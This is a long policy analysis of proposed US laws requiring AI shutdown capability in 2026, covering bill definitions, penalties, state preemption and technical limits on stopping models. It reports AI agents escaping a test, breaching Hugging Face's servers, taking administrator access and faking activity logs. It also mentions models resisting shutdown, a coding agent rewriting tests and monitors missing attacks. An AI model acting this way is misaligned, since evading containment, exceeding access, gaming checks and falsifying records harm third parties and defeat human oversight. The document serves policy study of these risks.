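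In a poll by the AP-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research, cited by CBS News, 64 per cent of respondents said AI was developing too fast, and about eight in ten wanted the government to ensure that humans stay in control of it. A single poll cannot show how much of this concern came from the breach. It also does not establish support for a particular bill, since respondents who want human control may disagree about who should have the power to shut a system down.

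Congress had little time to respond. By mid-September the House had one week of work left before a break lasting until after the midterm elections, and Speaker Mike Johnson said that AI legislation could not be rushed.

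## Shutdown bills in Congress, July to December 2026

Members of Congress introduced or announced more than half a dozen bills on dangerous AI between July and November 2026. The AI Kill Switch Act deals most directly with shutdown. It would require large AI companies to be able to stop their systems, and would let the federal government order them to do so. It had not become law by early December, but its main sponsor wants Congress to pass it before the session ends. Some of its clauses differ from what its supporters describe.

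### Which companies and models the bill covers

The U.S. House of Representatives lists the bill as H.R. 9917, introduced on 23 July. The sponsor's draft of 13 July matches the introduced bill on every threshold, deadline and penalty reported in Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). The bill would put the Secretary of Homeland Security in charge, acting through the department's Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency.

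A system counts as "covered technology" if the computing power used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at American cloud prices. To count as a "covered entity", a company must operate such a system, or a product that incorporates one, and offer it to others through a hosted service or a programming interface. It must also have earned at least $500 million from the technology in the previous calendar year. Companies that provide a system only for personal, academic or non-commercial use are exempt.

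California's SB 53 counts all of a company's revenue, but H.R. 9917 counts only revenue "from such technology". If a new company released its first model in March and earned $2 billion from it by December, the bill, read literally, would not apply to that company until January, because the model earned nothing in the previous year. The bill would usually cover an established developer already because of an older model.

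The reference to products that incorporate a covered system could also apply to companies that do not hold the model's weights. A firm that sells a coding assistant built on someone else's model can cut off its own customers, but only the model's developer can stop the model itself. The department would have to specify in its rules what such a firm must be able to do.

The bill probably does not cover a developer that only publishes its weights for download, since a download is not much like a hosted service, but it could cover one that also sells access to the model. The bill does not limit such a company's duty to the copies it controls. California's drafters added that limit only in their fourth definition of a full shutdown.

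The Secretary would have to update both definitions within 90 days of enactment and every year after that, considering the burden on small businesses, the capabilities of the systems and the way developers release their weights. This would probably let the department extend the law to a smaller company with a dangerous model, so Governor Newsom's objection to SB 1047, that it ignored small models, would apply less to this bill.

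### What a company would have to be able to do

The Secretary would also have 90 days to issue a rule requiring each covered company to maintain the technical capability to do four things:

- stop inference
- end users' access
- suspend access for particular accounts, users or patterns of use that the company or the Secretary considers risky
- shut the system down

H.R. 9917 does not define "shut down", whereas SB 1047 listed what had to stop. Because H.R. 9917 lists stopping inference separately, shutting down presumably means something more, such as halting training or cutting power to the servers. The bill also sets no time limit for any of the four actions, although the department could add one in its rule.

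The U.S. House of Representatives draft directs the Secretary to consider requiring the ability to throttle, but doesn't make it mandatory. The sponsors' announcement, the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), describes it as a requirement, and so does Anadolu Agency. The draft lists throttling among several graduated measures for the Secretary to consider, including disabling a single capability and moving dependent operations to a backup system or an earlier version. The Secretary must also consider whether a measure could disrupt critical infrastructure. After considering all this, the Secretary could require only the four basic capabilities and still comply with the bill.

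The timetable looks unrealistic. Federal agencies normally have to invite and answer public comments before issuing a rule, and OSHA took about 15 months to issue its chemical safety rule after Congress ordered one. The bill also gives the department 180 days to publish voluntary standards on how to shut a system down, so companies could have to comply with the duty about three months before they received any guidance on meeting it.

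A company would have to report a covered incident within 15 days of becoming aware of it. California's SB 53 sets the same deadline, but it also has a shorter one for imminent danger to life, which the federal bill lacks. Federal and state freedom-of-information laws would not apply to the nonpublic information that companies submit under the bill, so outsiders might never learn that an incident had happened.

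### The four kinds of covered incident

The Secretary could issue a shutdown order only after determining that a covered incident "has occurred". Any one of the following would qualify, provided it happened outside testing:

- sabotage of, or interference with, a lawful instruction to shut the system down
- conduct that the developer or operator did not intend and that causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million of economic damage
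- concealment by the system of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
- a "loss-of-control scenario", in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend

The bill gives examples of loss of control, such as a system that changes its own safety restrictions or gains access to its own weights without permission.

Only the clause on deaths and economic damage requires harm, so the bill avoids the gap in SB 53, under which a loss of control counts only if somebody dies or is injured. But the other clauses are very broad. If a coding agent meant to fix a program instead rewrites the tests so that the broken program passes, it has pursued a goal its developer did not intend, and on a literal reading the company must report it. The main protection against a shutdown order in such a case is that the order must be "proportionate to the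 nature and immediacy of such incident".

Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation, who supports the bill, said it would let the government act when a deployed system "poses a credible risk of catastrophic harm". But under the draft, an order requires that an incident has already happened, and credible risk appears only in the graduated measures that the Secretary must consider. The difference may be small in practice, since a covered incident has already occurred if a model hides a dangerous plan from its monitors.

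The sponsors say the bill addresses the June order against Anthropic, in which the Commerce Department "had to awkwardly use an export law". But on the public evidence, nothing that happened in June would have met the bill's definition of a covered incident. Researchers found a way round Fable 5's safeguards, but the model had not resisted a shutdown, concealed anything from a monitor or caused known damage on the required scale, so Homeland Security could not have used the bill to withdraw it. The bill does not restrict export controls, so the Commerce Department could still use them, and officials would have an obvious reason to do so if they could not prove a covered incident.

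### Orders, appeals and penalties

Before issuing an order, the Secretary would have to consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence but would not need their agreement. The company would have to preserve the model's weights and operating records, notify users where practicable, and confirm that it had carried out the order. Homeland Security would have to verify compliance through an audit, inspection or other forensic method, and report to Congress. Because the company would have to keep the weights, an order presumably could not require it to delete the model.

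The company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and the order would stay in force meanwhile. If the Secretary did not answer within five days, the request would count as denied. The company could also petition the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days of the order. It would be in a much better position than Anthropic was in June, when Anthropic had no published standard to argue against and mostly had to negotiate.

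The procedure still has gaps. The official who issues an order is the first to review it, and the bill sets no expiry date for the order and no test for lifting it. Customers have no right to petition, so a business like Legion, the legal technology company that sued over the June order, would need another basis for its case.

A company could face penalties of up to $2 million a day for violating the general requirements and up to $20 million a day for violating the emergency provisions. It would first get notice and an opportunity for a hearing. The Attorney General could also sue, even before a violation.

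An exception for technical defects could undermine these penalties. A defect that leads to a violation does not count as a violation if the company corrects it within 30 days of discovering it. If the department ordered a shutdown and the mechanism failed because of a software fault that took a week to repair, the exception, read literally, would cover the whole week, even though the model kept running. The drafters probably had smaller faults in mind, and a court might interpret the exception that way, but the drafters could remove the doubt by making the exception inapplicable to emergency orders.

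### Would the bill have covered the Hugging Face breach?

Lieu's office says the bill addresses the problems caused by the Hugging Face breach, but in the same sentence refers to future incidents involving "a deployed AI model". The breach began in a test and mostly involved an unreleased research model.

The bill probably would not have exempted the model for being unreleased. The draft defines the covered technology only by its computing cost. It requires the company, not each system, to offer services to third parties, although Broadband Breakfast reads this as a condition for the system. OpenAI sells access to other large models and almost certainly earned more than $500 million from them in 2025, so its duties would seem to extend to any system that cost enough to develop, including one it had not released. OpenAI could reply that the bill was meant to regulate only the products that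 earned the money.

The agents' behaviour also fits the definition of an incident. They pursued a goal OpenAI had not set, and METR found that some had faked parts of their activity logs. It is less clear whether this happened "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing".

The bill defines red-teaming as structured testing that takes place "in a controlled environment", simulates real-world conditions and uses adversarial methods to find a system's flaws. It does not define "other structured testing". OpenAI could argue that ExploitGym, with its fixed tasks and automatic scoring, was structured testing in any ordinary sense. The agents were still trying to complete those tasks, or to cheat at them, when they broke into Hugging Face. If other testing also had to meet every condition in the definition of red-teaming, the words "other structured testing" would add nothing. The exclusion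 also has a sensible purpose, since developers might test less thoroughly if every alarming result had to be reported to the government.

Homeland Security could answer that an environment is no longer controlled once the agents inside it have reached the open internet. If a prototype car crashes through the fence of a closed test track and hits somebody on a public road, the collision happened outside the track even though the test was still running. Hugging Face had not agreed to take part in a test, and its production servers were not part of a simulation. There is little reason to apply an exclusion meant for careful testing to a company whose containment has failed.

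The department's reading seems slightly better for what the agents did on Hugging Face's servers, but OpenAI's is stronger for what they did inside its test environment, such as faking logs. The definition of loss of control also repeats the testing exclusion, which helps OpenAI because the agents formed their goal during the test. A company facing $20 million a day would have a respectable argument, and officials would have to decide whether to act before any court had settled it.

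An order could not have stopped the attack, because it had ended a week before OpenAI knew the agents were its own, but an order might have hurried OpenAI's search for the remaining versions of the model. The duty to maintain a shutdown capability might have helped more if the department's rule had required companies to track every running copy.

The bill might have made its biggest difference in May. By 26 May, agents had reached the internet during training runs, which may not count as testing. If those escapes met the rest of the definition, OpenAI would have had to report them by about 10 June, a month before the attack on Hugging Face. The department would then have known that OpenAI's containment was failing. Oddly, the bill would cover these milder escapes more clearly than the attack.

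Congress could fix this by ending the exclusion when a system acts on computers whose owner has not agreed to the test. The Department of Homeland Security could not easily make this change by rule, because the bill directs it to update the definitions of covered companies and covered technology but not the definition of a covered incident.

### The rival proposals

| Proposal | Who could require a stop | When |
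|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act (House bill) | Secretary of Homeland Security | After a covered incident |
| FRONTIER Act (House bill) | Secretary of Commerce | When a developer's activity presents an imminent catastrophic risk |
| AI Emergency Button Act (Senate bill) | The company | When the company decides that it is necessary |
| Stop Rogue AI Act (House bill) | No federal official; organisations would get guidance on controlling agents | Not applicable |
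| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (House and Senate bills) | Congress, through the ban itself | When a system meets the definition of superintelligence |

The FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, would let the Commerce Secretary issue an "emergency order" suspending or restricting a developer's "development, deployment, or internal use" of a frontier model, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). OpenAI's research model was in internal use, so such an order could have applied to it. But the Secretary would have to find an "imminent catastrophic risk", which would be hard to show for a breach that exposed a few datasets and credentials. The AI Kill Switch Act has a lower threshold but may exclude the test, so neither bill clearly covers the incident, which supporters of both now use as an example.

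The FRONTIER Act would also give officials more evidence to act on. Developers would have to submit their models to security audits by independent auditors accredited by the Commerce Department, according to Reuters' *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident, lawmakers propose 'kill switch'* (2026). In June, the department stopped two models without publishing any outside assessment. WLRN reports that the bill would also create an under secretary of commerce for AI security and allow civil or criminal penalties for companies that do not comply.

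The Stop Rogue AI Act concerns organisations whose systems agents operate in. The National Institute of Standards and Technology would write standards for identifying an agent's builder, monitoring the agent in real time and letting people revoke its access, according to Giella (2026), in *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress*. Hugging Face ended the July attack by revoking the agents' access, without knowing whose agents they were. Revoking access does not shut a model down, but it can protect a victim when the developer has not noticed the problem or will not help.

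Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar propose to ban superintelligent AI. According to Crowell & Moring, their bill would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency existed to protect the public. Its criteria for superintelligence include the ability to keep operating when a person tries to shut the system down and the ability to enter secured systems without authorisation. The bill would therefore forbid a system that can defeat its shutdown mechanism, whereas Lieu's bill would require the mechanism and provide for a response if it failed. If meeting one criterion were enough, the Sanders-Casar ban might already apply to the models that broke into Hugging Face.

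On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed a voluntary accord on "super intelligence". The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company. The accord has no legal force, so a company that ignored it would mainly risk its reputation and its relations with the administration. Those relations can matter a great deal, as the June order showed.

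### Kennedy's bill and Rand Paul's objection

Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, wanted Congress to require a shutdown mechanism but let companies decide when to use it. Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, listed his AI Emergency Button Act alongside bills from Sanders and Senator Josh Hawley, and reported that senators expected none of them to advance. Kennedy told Everett and Gold (2026), in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*, that an AI bill "would be impossible" before the midterm elections, but he thought his own idea might still be feasible.

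On 16 September Kennedy asked for unanimous consent, a procedure that lets the Senate pass a bill quickly if no senator objects. Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, objected. He said Congress should understand the technology better before imposing broad requirements that could affect search engines and medical software. "Are doctors going to have to build a kill switch into drug prescription analysis?" he asked, according to Anews. He offered to set up a bipartisan committee to study superintelligent AI and possible safeguards.

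Kennedy refused because he thought another study would only cause delay. The New York Sun's *Rand Paul Spikes Kennedy’s Bill To Mandate AI ‘Kill Switches’* reports that he called his bill imperfect but necessary and complained that lawmakers would never get off their "ice cold, lazy butts".

Lieu's bill answers Paul's question fairly well. A hospital that uses AI to check prescriptions would not earn $500 million a year by selling that system to others, so it would have no duty to build anything. It could still lose the system if the government stopped the underlying model, which is a reason to require a backup and advance warning. The House bill only requires these to be considered or to be provided where practicable. Paul's point about breadth is stronger against a duty that applies to every "advanced AI model", the phrase Kennedy used to describe his own bill.

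A study could help define when a model should stop, the question on which the bills disagree most. Congress has much less need of one to decide whether the provider of a large hosted model should be able to switch it off. It could impose that limited duty now and leave the harder question to the committee Paul wanted.

### Who should decide

A company's engineers would operate the shutdown mechanism even under Lieu's bill, although Kennedy contrasts a switch controlled by companies with one controlled by the government. The disagreement is therefore over whether anyone outside the company may require it to act. Anadolu Agency points out that Homeland Security would have no direct access to developers' servers, and DW objects that the bill would therefore still depend on the cooperation of profit-driven companies.

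Companies know their own systems and can respond fastest. But they lose money and research time when they stop a model, and people who have just launched a test may be slow to see it as dangerous. OpenAI's on-call staff saw no need to stop the ExploitGym run in June. A government may judge the risk to outsiders more fairly, but it can also act on poor evidence or to settle a political dispute. It would be sensible to let either one stop a system, with a published standard and quick outside review when the government does so.

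Lisa Klaassen and Frazier ask who would order a shutdown, when it would be justified, and what it would turn off. The AI Kill Switch Act is fairly clear on the first question, since it names the Secretary and requires consultation. Its definitions bearing on the second are broad in one place and uncertain in another. It barely addresses the third, because "shut down" could mean anything from closing a service to halting every training run on the same family of models.

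Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, doubts that government should have the power at all. In Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026), he says officials are "very unlikely" to be able to use such a law immediately against a cyber intrusion and "far more likely" to use it in the wrong ways. The July attack supports his point about speed, because it was over before the government could have known whose agents to stop, and the June order supports his worry about misuse. But officials have already shown they can stop a model without this law, so rejecting the bill would not remove the danger of misuse and would leave them with a power that has fewer conditions than the bill would set.

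Thierer also warns that companies would do the legal minimum and stop competing on safety, which would create "a sort of false baseline". That can happen with any minimum standard. The objection would be stronger if competition had already produced reliable containment, but models from both OpenAI and Anthropic broke out of tests in 2026.

Bill Gates thinks Congress is discussing the wrong safeguard. He prefers mandatory monitoring, and says AI systems have not reached the point where they "autonomously grab computers and can't be shut down", Giella reports. The July attack supports his case for monitoring, because OpenAI was able to stop its agents but did not know what they were doing. His claim about grabbing computers is less convincing, since the agents took administrator control of a research cluster. Shutdown and monitoring duties would also work better together, because an alert is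 of little use if nobody can act on it.

### Federal override of state law

Congress can preempt, or override, state laws on a subject. AI companies generally prefer one national rule to many different state rules. State officials fear that a weak federal law would cancel stronger state protections and leave nothing in their place.

The first version of the FRONTIER Act, a discussion draft from June called the Great American AI Act, would have preempted state rules for three years. State attorneys general could still have sought penalties, but the federal government could have frozen and overridden a state's lawsuit by filing its own, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. An administration friendly to a company could have used that clause to replace a strong state case with a weak federal one. Critics called the draft a giveaway to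 the AI industry.

As introduced in July, the FRONTIER Act would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, which are the main subjects of the laws in California, New York and Illinois. A duty to maintain a shutdown mechanism does not clearly fall under any of these, so a state might still have been able to create one. Developers would probably have argued that it was the kind of safety obligation Congress meant to make uniform.

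Lori Trahan, the bill's Democratic co-sponsor, changed her position after the election. Her outline of 19 November would keep state laws that protect people more than the federal law does and override only weaker ones, "to create a federal floor". She had not published the new bill text by 26 November. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites Politico reporting that Jay Obernolte, her Republican co-sponsor, had not agreed to the changes and that she might go ahead without him.

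A federal floor is hard to apply because a state law can be stricter than the federal one in some respects and looser in others. Illinois requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Lieu's bill allows 15 days, but its definition includes concealment and loss of control that hurt nobody. If a state had a shorter deadline for a narrower set of incidents, a court would have to decide which law was more protective, unless Congress told it to compare the laws clause by clause.

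Lieu accepts that federal rules may displace state ones if Congress first sets a reasonable standard, but he told Bloomberg Government in November that he would reject a bill that barred states from exceeding the federal standard. His AI Kill Switch Act displaces state law only on the release of information that companies submit, so California could still impose its own shutdown requirement if the bill passed. Lieu is drafting a separate bill that would set minimum federal standards for testing, audits and disclosure.

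### Prospects in early December

On 26 November, H.R. 9917 was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Rep. Ted Lieu had said in August that Congress needed to pass it that year (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year*, 2026). In November, he said the lame-duck session between the election and the new Congress was long enough to pass it. If the bill does not pass before 3 January, it will expire and Lieu will have to reintroduce it.

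The lame-duck session looks unpromising for shutdown bills. Republicans still control both chambers, and lawmakers who want an AI measure in the year-end defence bill have concentrated on exports of advanced chips to China. Kennedy told Everett and Gold in September that AI legislation was unlikely to pass in the lame duck.

Lieu will have more influence in January. On 18 November, House Democrats elected him caucus chair, the fourth-highest post in their leadership. Lau and colleagues put the new Democratic majorities at 56 to 44 in the Senate and at least 259 to 173 in the House. Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047 and SB 53, won a House seat. Nathaniel Moran, the Republican sponsor of the AI Kill Switch Act, will co-chair a new AI safety caucus that already has more than two dozen members from both parties.

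These majorities are too small to pass a contested bill alone. Most bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster in the Senate, so Democrats will need at least four Republicans. If President Trump vetoes the bill, overriding him takes two-thirds of each chamber, or 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate when everyone votes. Democrats would be 31 votes short in the House and 11 short in the Senate.

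Trump has given little reason to expect that he would sign these bills. On 14 September, after the heads of several AI companies had called for slower AI development, he wrote that strong regulation would drive those companies into "oblivion and bankruptcy". He also called the claim that AI would take over and destroy the world a "hoax". Before the midterms he promised to become "Mr. Veto" if Republicans lost, though that was a general campaign threat. His administration has, however, been willing to stop AI models when it thought national security was at stake. A bill that gives his Homeland Security Secretary more power might appeal to him more than one that mainly adds paperwork.

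Public opinion favours some kind of action. Lieu's office cites a poll by the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group, in which 86 per cent of voters supported a guaranteed shutdown capability. People readily agree that a dangerous machine should have an off switch, and the poll probably did not ask them to consider the loss of a service or the risk of political misuse. In an exit poll cited by Crowell & Moring, 56 per cent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. That figure combines two issues, and voters also passed more than 40 ballot measures restricting data centres, so many may have been thinking about electricity bills.

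The new House leaders must also decide which committees will handle AI. Hakeem Jeffries, who is due to become Speaker, has not ruled out a select panel, but some incoming committee leaders are lobbying against one to protect their jurisdictions. The dispute affects the shutdown bills because Lieu's bill would give emergency powers to Homeland Security and the FRONTIER Act would give similar powers to Commerce. If both passed unchanged, a developer could receive orders from two departments under different tests, and Commerce would still have its export controls.

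## What can be switched off, and what can be proved

The AI Kill Switch Act would require the same four capabilities of every company it covers. How well a company can provide them depends on where copies of its model run and who holds those copies. A provider that keeps a model on servers it controls may be able to withdraw it in an evening, as Anthropic did in June, while one that has distributed the weights may be unable to stop the copies at all. The table compares seven common arrangements.

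| Arrangement | Who can stop the model | General means | How completely | What a regulator could inspect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In training | The developer, or the owner of any rented machines | End the training job or cut off the machines | Fully for that run, though saved copies remain | Job records, computing bills, the list of saved copies |
| Hosted by the provider | The provider and its cloud companies | Withdraw access and stop inference | Fully, if the provider knows of every copy | A timed drill, server records, an inventory of copies |
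| In a customer's cloud | The customer, the cloud company and sometimes the provider | Withhold a software key, suspend the account or turn off the machines | Fully, if whoever holds the controls cooperates | The contract, the access settings, a joint drill |
| Weights licensed to a company | The licensee | End the licence, then sue if the licensee carries on | Only as far as the licensee complies | The licence, a certificate of deletion, the licensee's machines |
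| Open weights | Each person who runs a copy | Remove the public download and ask users to stop | Never fully, once others have copies | Download counts, but no list of running copies |
| Stolen weights | The thief, or the owner of the machines the thief uses | Find the machines, then seize them or cut them off | Unknown | Access records that show the theft, and any seized machines |
| On personal devices | The device's owner and sometimes the software's maker | Delete the model, or disable it through an update | Partly, since offline devices miss the update | Update records and the share of devices that installed it |

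### Copies in other people's hands

A bank might run a model inside its own account at a cloud company so that its customers' records never leave that account. The bank can turn off the machines, and the cloud company can suspend the account. The model's provider may also be able to stop the model by withholding a key that the software needs. But if the software checks the key only at start-up, a copy that is already running will keep running until someone restarts it. The provider can therefore have a contractual right to stop the bank's copy but no practical way to do so, and a regulator would have to check both the contract and the technical settings.

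If the provider licenses the weights outright, it usually keeps only legal rights over them, such as the right to end the licence and sue. The bank can certify that it has deleted the files, but nobody can prove that every backup is gone. SB 1047's final wording left open whether such a copy was still "controlled by a developer".

Someone who steals weights still needs machines to run them. For the largest models, that means many data-centre chips, which a criminal would probably have to rent. The cloud company could cut that customer off, but it would first need a reason to suspect them. A government that stole the weights could use its own machines. The developer's access records might show that the weights were stolen, but would give little information about where the copy went.

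Many AI features on a phone send each request to a hosted model, and they stop working when the provider stops the servers. Models stored on the device itself have to be found before they can be shut down. Charlotte Wilson of the security firm Check Point made this point about AI in general, telling ITPro that it runs on phones, laptops and data-centre networks, and "You'd have to find all of it before you could shut it down." The most capable models are too large to run on a phone, so for now personal devices are a smaller worry than stolen or published weights on rented machines.

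### The technical gap

Once copies are outside the provider's reach, someone has to find them before they can be stopped. In *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a study for the research organisation RAND, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) warn that containment may fail if an AI system gains control of significant resources before anyone detects the danger. They consider firewalls and malware detection essential but possibly insufficient. Open models make detection harder, because people can obtain and modify them with little oversight.

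Researchers have found that some models interfere with shutdown in tests. The Institute for Security and Technology's *An AI Loss of Control “Warning Shot”* (2026) treats such findings as part of a gradual weakening of human oversight that has already begun. A shutdown mechanism should therefore work without the model's cooperation, for example by acting on the machines and the network instead of instructing the model to shut down.

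Customers can sometimes stop an agent without changing the model behind it. According to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026), Salesforce's MuleSoft sells Agent Kill Switch, which blocks the credentials an agent needs to work. An operator can halt a single request, a session, an agent or a whole company account. The vendor says the stop holds even if the agent tries to evade it, but that claim warrants caution until outsiders have tested it. Hugging Face ended the July attack similarly, by revoking access.

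Much less work exists on what to do when these measures fail. Gruetzemacher (2026) criticises this gap and proposes a framework for both responding immediately and preparing infrastructure and institutions. In an exploratory paper for RAND, Vermeer considers what the United States could do alone and at short notice against a rogue AI that had already spread around the world. The options are a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse, which damages electronics over a wide area, a shutdown of the global internet, and specialised AI tools to fight the rogue system. A pulse or an internet shutdown would cause much of the damage to hospitals and power grids that people fear from the AI itself, so keeping copies of an AI where they can be shut down is far less damaging than trying to recover control afterwards.

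### The evidential gap

A regulator can send a train towards a red signal to see whether it brakes, but it is harder to check a shutdown capability that a company has never used. The U.S. House draft of the AI Kill Switch Act provides for audits, telemetry and inspections after a shutdown order but does not require a test before one. Homeland Security could demand documents and sworn testimony about the mechanism, and might be able to require testing in its rule.

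**Attestation** usually means that a company officer signs a statement that the mechanism works. This is easy to do and makes a named person answerable, but it shows only what that person believes or is willing to claim. Engineers also use the word for something stronger. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* explains that modern AI chips have "remote attestation", which lets them prove their configuration and state to someone elsewhere. A regulator could use it to check what software a machine is running, but not to find a machine that the company had left off its list.

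In **an audit**, an outsider examines the procedures, the inventory of copies and the staff's permissions. An auditor might discover that the engineer on duty at night has no authority to stop the most profitable model. Some audits should come at short notice. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) objects that the "periodic" inspections allowed by that bill could give companies time to move incriminating equipment. Rehman claims no legal expertise, but the objection is sound and applies more strongly to model weights, which are easier to move than chips.

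**Telemetry** is the records that machines produce automatically, such as how many requests they answer and how much power they use. It covers the whole year, whereas an auditor may come for a week. Telemetry can show that traffic fell to zero after a shutdown, but it cannot show in advance whether the switch would work. The company also produces most of the records, and some of OpenAI's agents faked parts of their own activity logs in July. A regulator would want records that the model cannot alter, and could compare them with bills from the cloud company or the electricity supplier.

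**A live drill** is the only one of these that tests both the mechanism and the people who use it. An examiner could send the staff on duty a realistic alert, time how long they take to decide and how long the model keeps answering, then check whether any copy is still running. To avoid disrupting customers, the company could stop the model in only one region or stop a version it was about to retire, but a partial drill does not show that the company can find every copy.

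The events of 2026 were in effect two unplanned shutdown drills. Anthropic took two public models offline in less than five hours, while OpenAI needed about ten days to track down the versions of a mostly internal model. Public products are probably much easier to stop than research copies spread across a company's machines, because their customers and servers are known. A regulator that tested only the public product could therefore greatly overestimate the company's ability to shut down its models.

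One successful drill would not prove much either. According to Axios, Anthropic tested its monitoring ten times against 40 simulated attacks for its risk report on Claude Opus 4.6. The monitoring missed 20 of the attacks every time, caught eight every time, and caught the other 12 in only some trials. The company's headline figure of 50 per cent therefore seems to count any attack caught at least once. A single trial would on average have caught between 23 and 47 per cent. Anthropic may have improved the system since, but a switch that depends on an alert will fail when the alert does, and only repeated tests can show how often that happens.

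METR tested Anthropic's system differently, by spending three weeks attacking it. It found several vulnerabilities that Anthropic had not known about, and the company has since fixed some of them. Somani and colleagues recommend that developers set out clearly who must act as an incident worsens, and practise the response regularly.

Few businesses that use AI seem to have practised shutting it down. In a survey by the software company Kiteworks, reported by ITPro, 79 per cent of organisations had no tested way to shut down an active AI agent in real time, compared with the 60 per cent Kiteworks had forecast. Kiteworks sells security products and has an interest in alarming results. Its 459 respondents were security and compliance staff at organisations that use AI, so the figure is weak evidence about developers. It suggests, however, that a provider could not rely on its customers to stop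 their own agents.

### The legal gap

Even if a shutdown mechanism works and a regulator has seen it work, a government may be unable to use it on the right model at the right time.

#### Foreign providers

The AI Kill Switch Act's definition of a covered company has no nationality test, so it could include a foreign provider with enough revenue. The Secretary could investigate outside the United States only where other applicable law allowed it. A foreign company with American offices, customers or bank accounts would have reason to obey an order, but one with none of these could ignore it. The government might then block the service or pressure the American companies that host it. That would keep the model from some Americans but leave it running elsewhere.

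An order against an American provider has the opposite problem, because it can cut off foreign hospitals and companies that had no part in the decision. The June shutdown cut off customers around the world because Anthropic could not sort them by nationality.

#### Contested facts

A shutdown order under the act would depend on a finding that a covered incident had occurred, and people who accept the same account of events can still disagree about whether one did. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute told Reason shortly after the Hugging Face breach that, by most accounts, OpenAI's system "was directed to do something, and then did it". METR later reported that some agents had recognised that the attack was outside their task. Thierer did not have that evidence in July, and an official who had to decide within a day would not have it either.

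Somani and colleagues found no clear thresholds for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response, and no common framework among governments for analysing such a loss. Whoever makes a determination under the act would have to settle both questions case by case, with the company's lawyers contesting each step.

Officials also have to know whose model it is, or they have nobody to send an order to. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes a role-playing exercise in which participants acted as senior members of the US National Security Council during a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. Identifying the source emerged as key to shaping the international response. An exercise cannot show what real officials would do, but the July attack supports the point, because Hugging Face could not tell whose agents were involved.

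The poor quality of early evidence is an argument for short orders. If an order lapsed after, say, seven days unless officials renewed it with better evidence, they could act quickly on a suspicion without committing themselves to it. The act does not require orders to expire in this way.

#### Services that depend on the model

The act would require the company to tell users about an order where practicable, but it does not allocate the losses. A clinic that loses its record-keeping software still owes its patients the same care, and its contract with the software supplier may excuse interruptions caused by a government order. The supplier's contract with the model's provider may have a similar clause. The clinic would then bear a loss it did not cause, from an order it could not appeal. Legislators could leave such losses to contracts and insurance, as they do for many other interruptions,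 but small customers have little power to negotiate either.

### What $20 million a day would mean

The act's highest penalty is $20 million for each day a company violates the emergency provisions. A company at the revenue threshold of $500 million a year takes in about $1.37 million a day. The maximum penalty is almost 15 times that, so few companies of that size could defy an order for long.

For the largest developers, the penalty is much lighter. In May 2026 Anthropic stated a revenue run rate of $47 billion, which is its recent revenue scaled to a full year. That is about $129 million a day. Twenty million dollars is between 15 and 16 per cent of a day's revenue, and the ordinary penalty of $2 million a day would be about 1.6 per cent.

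These percentages make defiance look cheaper than it would be. The run rate covers all of Anthropic's products, while an order might stop only one model. On revenue alone, obeying would cost a company more than the maximum penalty only if the model earned more than $20 million a day, or $7.3 billion a year. The break-even point is higher in practice, because stopping a model also saves the cost of running it and some customers would move to the company's other models.

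The European Union's maximum fine for general-purpose models is 3 per cent of annual worldwide turnover. For a company with a turnover of $47 billion, that is $1.41 billion, or about 70 days of the American penalty. The American penalty is therefore heavier than the European maximum only if the company's defiance lasts longer than that. Congress could make the daily penalty equally heavy for large and small companies by setting it as a share of revenue.

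The fine would probably come after the emergency, because the company could first demand a hearing. Meanwhile, the Attorney General could ask a federal court for "appropriate relief", and a judge could order the company to comply. Executives who disobey a court order risk punishment for contempt. In a real emergency, that threat would probably matter more to a very large company than the daily fine.

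### The switch as a target

A mechanism that can stop an important model would attract attackers. In the Washington Examiner's *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it*, a group of lawyers and technologists argue that a mandatory switch would create new risks for critical infrastructure without solving the problem it is meant to address. They prefer rigorous testing, security by design and resilience. They open with a scenario in which a rogue AI changes the passwords on its own servers and locks out the people trying to stop it.

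The scenario is less fanciful than they suggest, since OpenAI's agents gained administrator access to a research cluster in July. But it is a reason to build a better switch rather than to have none. If the shutdown mechanism relies on the same passwords as the servers, whoever takes over the servers also takes over the switch. A separate mechanism, with its own credentials and its own way of cutting power or network connections, would still work.

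A legal duty to keep the ability to shut down hosted models adds little risk, because any company that serves a model over the internet can already withdraw it, and an attacker who gains enough control of its systems can already cause an outage. The risk would grow if the law required a new remote channel into every provider's systems, particularly one that government staff could operate, because an attacker could then stop several companies' models with a single theft of credentials. The AI Kill Switch Act does not require such a channel.

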